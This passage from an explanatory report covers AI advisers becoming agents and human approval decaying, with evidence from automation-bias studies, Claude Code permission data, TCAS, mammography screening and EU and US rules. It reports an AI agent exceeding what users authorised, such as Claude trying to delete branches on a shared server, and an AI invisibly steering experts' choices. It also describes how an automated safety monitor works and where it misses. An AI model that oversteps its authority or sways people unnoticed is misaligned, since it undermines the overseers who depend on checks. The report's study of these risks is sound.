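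The same model then sorted the tools into perception, reasoning and action. Searching for concert tickets counts as perception, while editing a file or sending cryptocurrency counts as action. To check the model's labels, fourteen people with degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

Stein found download figures for 3,854 of the servers, which offered about a quarter of the tools. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% overall, and from 21% to 71% among servers from registered companies. The main cause was the spread of general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. Tools had also become easier to make. The share of new servers that showed signs of being written with AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

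Developers still publish more tools for reading than for acting. The difference appears in what people download:

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

These figures show strong demand for agents that can act, but they don't measure how often each tool is used, because Stein counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. Suppose a browser server has 20 tools for clicking and typing and five for reading pages. A developer who installs it only to read pages adds 20 action uses and five perception uses to the total.

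Stein also warns that downloads may mostly reflect what developers try out rather than what they use routinely. He cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where tool calls by agents made up only about 15% of the text processed by late 2025. He also cites a survey in which 68% of organisations with agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person had to intervene. An agent with an action tool may therefore act rarely, or only under supervision.

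Software work accounts for 90% of server downloads in the sample, so the trend may not hold in law or medicine. The figures also leave out the ready-made connectors that people add to chatbots, so they would barely reflect the changes to ChatGPT's Slack and Notion apps, even if every customer had accepted the new permissions.

The action share could have risen even if every read-only agent from 2024 stayed read-only, because most of the new installations were for acting. Monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 to 14 million in roughly a year. If the shares of 27% and 65% applied to those totals, downloads of action tools grew from about 22,000 to 9.1 million, while downloads of tools for reading and reasoning grew more than eightyfold, from about 58,000 to 4.9 million. This calculation is crude because the totals count servers and the shares count tools.

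To find out whether advisory systems changed, a researcher would have to follow the same deployments over time. Stein recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 for older servers and in February 2026 for newer ones. If a calendar server could only read in January 2025 but gained a tool for sending invitations by October, the data would show it with that tool from the start. The earliest action share may therefore be too high, and the true rise larger than Stein measured. For the same reason, the study can't detect permission creep on any individual server. It is more useful as an early sign of where agents are spreading, which is how Stein proposes regulators use it.

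### Whether advice was ever the plan

OpenAI's early choices suggest that it always intended to build an agent and released the part that reads first. If so, its move beyond advice was planned rather than a result of drift. Some of the first ChatGPT plugins, released in 2023 within months of the chatbot's launch, were meant for tasks such as booking travel and ordering groceries. In September 2026, Altman described dots as a helper inspired by the films people watched when they were growing up, and compared using one to delegating work to an engineer or a chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. He may have been describing the ambition in hindsight to suit a new product, but the plugins had shown signs of it three years earlier.

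GitHub introduced Copilot as an AI pair programmer. In pair programming, two people take turns at the keyboard, and a copilot also flies the aircraft, so neither term implied that the software would only make suggestions. The 2021 version probably did only that because the models of the time couldn't reliably finish a longer task.

If so, these changes came when they did more because models improved than because anyone became less cautious. The histories of ChatGPT and Copilot are then weak evidence that a system deliberately deployed as an adviser will become an agent, but better evidence of how suppliers behave. A company that sells agents makes no commitment to keep a read-only product read-only, and a customer who buys such a product should expect an offer of write access within a year or two.

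The customer may see the same events differently. Suppose a law firm connected ChatGPT to its files in 2025 because ChatGPT could search them but not change them. When OpenAI later adds write access, the firm faces a decision it thought it had already made. If the firm considers the new permission and accepts it, it has chosen to turn its adviser into an agent. But if an administrator clicks through the new authorisation just to get search working again, the firm has experienced permission creep, whatever OpenAI had planned.

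OpenAI's release notes don't show which firms deliberately chose write access and which accepted it without considering it. OpenAI could distinguish them using its own records, by checking how many workspaces with a read-only connection accepted the wider scopes, how soon they accepted, and how many then left the write actions switched off.

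## What happens to human approval when it is asked for often

An approval step can remain in place but stop working. Its value depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch, which can fall even if the software, staff and rules stay the same.

### Why checking decays

Suppose an employee approves an AI system's proposed actions all day, and 2% of them are wrong. At first she reads each proposal carefully and catches 60% of the errors, so she sees 12 errors in every 1,000 proposals. Nearly everything she reads is fine, so she starts to skim, and her catch rate falls to 15%. She now sees three errors in every 1,000. The system looks four times as reliable to her, even though its error rate hasn't changed, which gives her a reason to skim even more. Some of the errors she missed may surface weeks later, when she no longer remembers approving them.

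Refusing a proposal takes more effort than approving it. Approval lets the work continue, but a reviewer who refuses has to say what is wrong or do the task herself, and that effort is wasted if the proposal was fine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort.

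Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People with this bias may follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it. Complacency is a related decline in how closely people monitor a machine. In their classic review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that both occur when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that they affect experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice or training doesn't get rid of them. A programmer who approves commands while thinking about her code is dividing her attention in this way.

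*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes handing the task back to the person from time to time as a known way to prevent complacency. An approval step doesn't do this, because the person only judges the work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, notes that earlier studies had mixed results on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse.

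### Professionals who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

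Physicians given the unaltered recommendations scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The score averages six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three with planted errors, it averaged about 28 points across those three. Participants didn't have to use ChatGPT, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

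Every physician in the trial could use AI, so the results don't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation in which wrong recommendations pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals below their baseline without advice. The review adds that people defer more when advice is harder to check. Showing people the software's reasons doesn't reliably help, and sometimes makes them trust wrong advice more.

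Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

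Both experiments contained far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. In practice, rarer errors would do less total harm, but they would also give doctors less reason to be suspicious.

The participants also had no patients to harm, which may matter a good deal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who had no stake in the tasks and earn more by working fast. In all four studies without the bias, experts did tasks that fitted their own work. Three studies of such experts did find the bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker.

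### A police risk score that officers rarely change

Police in Spain use a program called VioGén to estimate whether a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer asks the victim a series of questions and enters her answers. The program multiplies each answer by a fixed weight and adds up the results to produce a risk score, which determines what protection the police give her. Officers can raise the score, but they leave it unchanged in 95% of cases, according to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by the foundation Eticas.

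The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint from the New York Times, describes the case of Lobna Hemid in Madrid in 2022. An officer entered answers to 35 yes-or-no questions, and the program rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating. She went home without further protection, and her husband killed her seven weeks later.

A rate of 95% doesn't prove that officers fail to check, since they may be raising exactly the scores that are too low. They also influence the score earlier, through the answers they enter.

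More changes by officers would not necessarily help either. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports a 2017 study that measured the program's accuracy at between 0.658 and 0.8, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. When one woman was attacked again and another was not, the program gave the first woman the higher score 66% to 80% of the time. It makes many mistakes, but a criminologist who has compared such tools called it one of the best available, and an officer who overrides it on instinct might do worse.

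The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of VioGén in January 2025 after questions about its effectiveness. The 95% figure predates the overhaul and may not describe the current version.

### Experts who adopt the software's preferences

People can also give up decisions while paying close attention. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts data about a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts used Claude Code to estimate how well an advice programme for farms worked and to recommend whether to expand or end it.

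The analysts faced four choices between two defensible options, such as whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option Claude would favour. Claude had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to give way if the data clearly supported the other. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip.

The analysts chose Claude's option 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant no influence. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when Claude disagreed with them than when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% justified their choices with arguments Claude had given them, but only 15% mentioned Claude. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than Claude's.

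The evidence about that final recommendation is weaker. Claude's stated preference for expanding or ending the programme shifted it by 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, however, the coin flips for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers registered their study plan only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

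The analysts later recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they weren't careless, and both options were reasonable. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of the analyses done without Claude had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without Claude and 65 with it. These results would give an employer good reason to keep using Claude. The danger is that many teams using the same model may all reach the same conclusion and mistake this for independent agreement.

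### Approving commands in Claude Code

Each person in the analysts' trial made a few important choices, while Claude Code users who approve commands one by one may make hundreds of small ones in a day. Anthropic published data on these approvals in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would replace them by default.

Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. This is plausible, but users also have more reasons to reject a plan. A user can reject a safe plan because she would prefer another approach, while she has little reason to object to a command to run the tests again.

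The settings files are better evidence that people find the prompts a nuisance. By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. 43% of users let Claude run any program written in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything a direct command can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed, so they had no approval step even before Anthropic changed the default.

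To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they knew was a coding study. At some point in each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, the automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown:

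| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check after auto mode. They caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to auto mode's, but they mainly caught commands that it had also blocked.

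The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that people check less carefully the more often they are asked. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when that command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 or more prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

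Fatigue can't be the main explanation, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh. A company that cut the number of prompts might avoid the later decline, but its reviewers would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

### Software takes over the approvals

Auto mode began in March 2026 as an optional preview. On August 14 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) also reported in *PSA*. Enterprise customers at first had to switch it on themselves. In October, Anthropic announced the extension to most other Claude apps. By December, auto mode was the default on all plans in newer versions of Claude Code, both in the terminal and in the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's guide *Choose a permission mode*. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves, which the guide recommends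 for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

OpenAI's Codex has a feature similar to Anthropic's, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*. A second AI agent gives the final approval for actions that go beyond the limits set for the first.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, explains how the check works. Reading files and editing code inside the project need no approval. Most other actions go through a fast filter that flags anything doubtful. A slower step then reasons about each flagged action and makes the final decision. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

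The check receives the user's messages and the commands Claude wants to run, but not Claude's explanations of them. Anthropic removed the explanations so that Claude couldn't persuade the check to make a bad decision, and the check performed worse in tests that included them. A human reviewer normally reads the explanation along with the command. Such explanations can persuade even experts, as the analysts who repeated Claude's arguments show.

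The check's main weakness is judging consent. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than its user had authorised, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change may not want it to overwrite the project's history.

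The user knows what she meant, so she can judge whether an action matches her intent better than any automated check can, provided she reads the approval prompt. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, but was an improvement for people who had switched the checks off.

### How much the comparison proves

The 1,053 people in the test lacked most of that advantage. They worked in an environment built for the study, on code that wasn't theirs. They had no files of their own to lose, and they knew less than a real user would about which commands were out of place. Like the online workers in the automation bias studies, they may also have wanted to finish quickly. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. The test is good evidence that people with little at stake catch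 few dangerous commands, but it doesn't show how many a programmer would catch in her own project.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using a model to grade the harm. It examined only sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

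Flagging alone could produce the difference. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which did serious harm. If the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, 6.3% of the flagged sessions would be harmful. If it flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63, the share would be 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't say what share of each mode's sessions was flagged. Users also chose their own mode at that time, so they may have used the two modes for different work.

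Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and it benefits when customers leave Claude to work on long tasks. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for merging, but those customers may have been more productive anyway. Apollo Research, an outside group, found weaknesses in the check. After Anthropic addressed them, the check still missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, which were deliberately harder than normal use.

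Despite these problems, the case for auto mode is strong for a user who had been clicking "approve" without reading. Even if the human catch rate in the controlled test were five times higher, it would still be below auto mode's. The case is much weaker for careful reviewers of systems where a mistake would do serious damage, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to such systems.

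### Interruptions in place of approvals

A user who stops approving each action may still be watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* provides evidence for this. It was published in February 2026, when manual approval was still the default. Newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

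The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where Claude stops. Anthropic concludes that people still oversee the work as they gain experience, but shift from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong.

The reasons for interrupting only partly support this. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrected Claude, which is a form of supervision. But in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had enough help or wanted something different. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. Experienced users may also interrupt more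 because they attempt harder tasks. And people who found Claude Code frustrating may have given up long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have differed from the start.

An interruption also comes later than an approval, so it doesn't help if Claude has already done something the user can't undo, such as sending an email. Such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls made through its programming interface, which other companies use to build products, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. About 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or an approval step, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.

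The last figure is an upper bound, because Claude did the classification and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. A person can also be involved without checking the AI's work. The share was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), so people were less involved where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

The study has other limits. It covers one company's models over a few months. Anthropic judged each of those calls separately, without seeing the sequence it belonged to or any later review in the customer's own systems. Some of the riskiest calls seem to have been security tests. Almost half of all calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to undo.

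### Plans in place of single actions

Programmers also supervise Claude by deciding what it should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. Together with the high rejection rate for plans, this suggests that many programmers still oversee Claude but now do so at an earlier stage.

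Reviewing a plan takes less time than reviewing every command, and a person can more easily judge whether the plan is what she wanted. But an AI can still take unwanted actions while carrying out a good plan. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches (separate copies of a project's code). Claude also tried to delete copies on a shared server, which the user may not have wanted. A plan to clean up old branches would have looked fine, so someone who reviews only plans depends on an automated check or limited permissions to stop such actions.

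The 70% estimate may also overstate people's control over plans. It comes from a model that read each session and attributed every decision to Claude or the user. If a user chose an approach because Claude had argued for it, the model might still have counted the decision as the user's. The analysts in the coin-flip trial would probably have made the same mistake about their own decisions.

Closer supervision is possible, but it reduces output. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal et al., 2026) observed 20 professionals using the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, so they completed less of the test. An employer who counted only finished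 tasks would have preferred the people who checked less, though 20 participants are too few to show how large the trade-off is.

The same pressure exists inside Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August 2026 the company's agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have built tools that show them what the agents are doing, so that they don't have to read everything. But these tools also determine what employees notice, much as Siegler's assistants determine which emails he answers.

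## Systems that stayed advisory, and the rules that kept them so

Google's cooling software, Control-IQ and Claude Code are well documented partly because they changed. Journalists and researchers write about such changes, but few companies announce that a program still only gives advice. A list of systems that changed therefore can't show how often advisory systems change.

Suppose 1,000 advisory systems go into use in the same year, and 50 of them gain write access within five years. If articles cover 40 of those 50 but only 10 of the 950 that stayed advisory, someone who relies on the articles will estimate that 80% of advisory systems gain write access, when only 5% did.

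To find the true figure, a researcher would have to choose her sample before knowing the outcomes. She could use purchasing records to list every advisory system that a group of hospitals bought in 2022, then check each one every year for new permissions and for staff who no longer review its output. She would also need to record when a hospital stopped using a system, because a system dropped after one year had little time to change. If 200 systems ran for three years on average and 30 changed, the rate would be 5 changes per 100 systems per year.

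Looking only at famous advisory systems can overstate how often such systems stay advisory, since they may be famous because they did. But even collision alerts in airliners and software that reads mammograms, which both look like good examples of stability, have partly moved beyond advice.

### Alerts that pilots have to follow

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns a crew when another aircraft comes too close. If the danger grows, it issues a "resolution advisory", such as an instruction to climb, descend or level off. The pilot normally flies the manoeuvre.

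The word "advisory" is misleading for TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on board aircraft. After a mid-air collision in which TCAS and the air traffic controller had given different instructions, aviation authorities decided that TCAS takes precedence, according to Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023). The pilot still executes the manoeuvre, but the rules leave her little to decide.

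Pilots often execute the manoeuvre badly. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* gives the results of a 2021 study by Eurocontrol, a European air traffic organisation:

| Type of alert | Flown correctly | Response fell short | No response, or a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All resolution advisories | 58.7% | 29.8% | 11.5% |
| "Climb" and "descend" only | 33.7% | 44.2% | 22.1% |

These figures don't show how many pilots disagreed with an alert. But most pilots who didn't follow an alert correctly did change their flight path in response, which suggests they were trying to comply.

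Airbus developed a mode in which the autopilot flies the collision avoidance manoeuvre. *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* (2011), from the European air traffic research programme SESAR, describes a trial in which the automatic response began within four seconds. The crew can take over at any time. On the A350 and A380, which all have this mode, crews left the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories. Airbus published that figure while encouraging airlines to activate the mode on other aircraft. The figure comes from more than 130,000 flights, but Airbus doesn't say how many of them had a resolution advisory. If there were only 100 advisories, the true share could plausibly be from 84% to 95%.

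Another Airbus function acts earlier, when TCAS gives its first warning and the aircraft has almost reached its target altitude. It slows the climb or descent without the crew having to do anything, so that a resolution advisory becomes unnecessary.

Few counts include the systems that stayed advisory, but one exists for Airbus's older models. In September 2021, 33% of A330s and 31% of the A320 family flew with the automatic mode enabled, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*. On the other two thirds, pilots still flew every manoeuvre themselves. The share has probably risen since, because Airbus has installed the mode by default on new A330s since 2012 and on new A320-family aircraft since 2017. The count covers only one manufacturer and can't be applied to office software, which a supplier can update overnight.

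### One radiologist where there had been two

In standard double reading, two radiologists examine each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could make the second reading unnecessary for most women. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

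Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse than double reading. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

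Some headlines went further and said that AI had cut interval cancers by 12%. With about 53,000 women in each group, that means roughly 82 cases with AI and 93 without it, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. The evidence for better detection at the screening itself is stronger. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers, while radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* adds that the false-positive rate was no higher.

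The trial cut reading work by almost 50%, the reduction it would have achieved if only one radiologist had read each scan. The AI remained an adviser in the sense that a radiologist still read every scan and the software did not control the diagnosis. But its score determined whether a second radiologist would also read the scan, and nobody had to approve that choice.

A randomised trial is a careful way to make this change. The trial supports replacing one of two readers, but it doesn't show what would happen if the AI replaced both. The remaining radiologist now has a harder job, because for most scans no colleague will catch what she misses. If she gets used to the scores being correct, she may trust a wrong one, as many radiologists did in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

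### The American exemption for software that doctors can check

Lawmakers have reason to separate advice from decisions, because a product that only advises seems to need less regulation. Any rule that does so is hard to apply when people always follow the advice.

In 2016 the US Congress removed software that meets four criteria from the legal definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. One criterion excludes software that analyses medical images, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), so a program that reads mammograms is a device even if it only gives advice. Under the fourth, the developer must intend the software to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when they diagnose or treat a patient.

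This criterion depends on the developer's intention and the software's design, so the software can be exempt even if a doctor accepts every recommendation without opening the explanation. The criterion also assumes that explanations help people reject wrong advice, but according to the evidence from medical education, they don't do so reliably.

The FDA relaxed its interpretation of the law in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated support for time-critical decisions as a reason to classify software as a device. The new guidance no longer does, according to the National Law Review. The FDA also said it would not enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, although it reads the law as calling for several options. This software must still meet the other criteria, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness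 Devices*.

Both changes make it easier for software to qualify in situations where doctors are less likely to check it. A doctor with only seconds to act can't review much, and a doctor given a single recommendation can accept it without comparing it with anything. However, there was a legal argument for the changes. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version argued it imposed conditions that were not in the statute. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual that the FDA made such substantial changes without asking for public comment.

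### The EU's exemption for preparatory tasks

The EU's AI Act imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and public services. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions. A system can qualify by performing only a preparatory task, such as translating or indexing documents that an official will then assess. Systems that profile people, such as those that produce credit scores, can't use the exemption.

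In principle, advice that people always follow fails this test, because it clearly influences the outcome. But the supplier assesses its own system before selling it, when nobody knows how customers will use it. For example, a tool that summarises applications for public benefits may seem preparatory at first. If officials later stop opening the applications, anything a summary leaves out can no longer affect their decisions. Rules triggered by changes to a deployed system might not apply, because the software hasn't changed.

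The 2024 Act also required suppliers that rely on the exemption to document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The register could help solve the selection problem, because it would list supposedly advisory systems before anyone knew whether they stayed advisory. The 2026 negotiations over changes to the Act covered registration, among other subjects, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

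SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the two institutions agreed on a new timetable in May. The duties for high-risk systems will now begin in December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Until then, suppliers gain little from the exemption, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

### When a credit score is already a decision

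Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits most decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with safeguards, or that the person has explicitly agreed to.

In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the CJEU, the EU's highest court, considered who makes the decision when an agency calculates a credit score and a bank uses it. A German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU held that if a score plays a "determining role", calculating it is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

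This rule covers advice that people always follow, because it depends on how lenders use the score. But how they use it is difficult to prove. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, pointed out within two weeks that the ruling left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could show this.

German courts then disagreed about how to establish that a lender relies on a credit score. In April 2025 a court in Bayreuth presumed that a lender who pays for a score relies on it, unless there is evidence to the contrary (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). Appeal courts in Munich and Nuremberg instead required specific proof in each case, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. The law requires lenders to consider other things, such as income, so these courts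 were reluctant to presume that the score was decisive. But that requirement doesn't show that a lender gives income any weight.

The original case ended in Wiesbaden in November 2025. The applicant had asked TeamBank for a €5,000 loan, and SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. TeamBank nevertheless classified the score it received as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan. It argued that the score was only one factor among many. The court still applied Article 22, partly because TeamBank had developed a special scoring model for this type of loan, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

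In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned four other judgments about SCHUFA and sent the cases back to Dresden, according to *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (ntv, 2026). *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) explains that applicants can demand more detail about how SCHUFA calculated a score if a company's decision depended decisively on it. SCHUFA doesn't have to disclose anything more for now, but *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the court made it easier for consumers to prove their case. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts"), Hubrig (2026) considers the rulings a dangerous precedent.

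In April 2026 German legislators created another exception by passing section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act. In the text published by the Bundestag, the section removes the Article 22 right for certain scores used to decide on contracts. A lender that relies on an authorised score therefore has less need to argue that the score is only advice. Under the 2023 ruling, such a law must include safeguards, among them the right to have a person intervene. *§ 37a Bundesdatenschutzgesetz*, a motion from the Free Voters group in Bavaria's state parliament, calls on the state government to press for an early evaluation of the new section at federal level.

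Article 22 itself may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi, describes as weakening it. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) sets out an April compromise that would keep the prohibition but clarify that a company can use the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and still have to negotiate with Parliament.

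### Real checks and documented checks

These rules impose extra duties on systems that make or strongly influence decisions, but none of them requires a system to remain advisory. The extra duties give companies a reason to describe their products as advice. Whether companies also have a reason to keep people checking that advice depends on what evidence regulators and courts demand.

PayTechLaw advises lenders who want to avoid Article 22 to show that they assess each application as a whole and that the score plays only a supporting role. It suggests that documented human involvement may help. A lender could follow this advice by actually weighing an applicant's income and savings against a poor score. It could also have an employee sign a form confirming that she has considered everything, without changing which applicants it refuses.

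The refusal rate alone doesn't distinguish these lenders. Suppose 1,000 applicants have low scores and a bank refuses 950 of them. If 900 would have failed on income anyway, only the other 100 show how much the score matters. The bank refused 50 of those and accepted 50, so the score was far from decisive, even though the refusal rate was 95%. If the bank had refused all 100, the score would have decided every case where the other evidence favoured the applicant. A court could ask for these figures, but neither applicants nor SCHUFA have access to them.

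The American exemption is easier to satisfy with design alone. A developer can add a page that explains each recommendation and never find out whether doctors read it. The page may still be useful, since a careful doctor can't check advice without knowing its basis. But the exemption gives the developer no reason to measure how often doctors catch the software's mistakes, and a low rate could be awkward evidence that they rely primarily on the software.

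The SCHUFA ruling gives companies a better incentive because calling a system advisory doesn't settle whether it is. Its main effect so far has been on transparency. *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (Huertas) describes the new scoring method SCHUFA introduced in March 2026. PPC Land reports that the company had promised to replace more than 250 possible factors with 12 and to let consumers calculate their own scores. That should help people find errors, but it gives banks no new reason to lend to someone with a low score. Germany's new consumer credit law, in force since November 20, 2026, may do more to change lending decisions. It puts more weight on checking whether an applicant can repay, according to iff (2026), a research institute in Hamburg.

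### Why people remain involved

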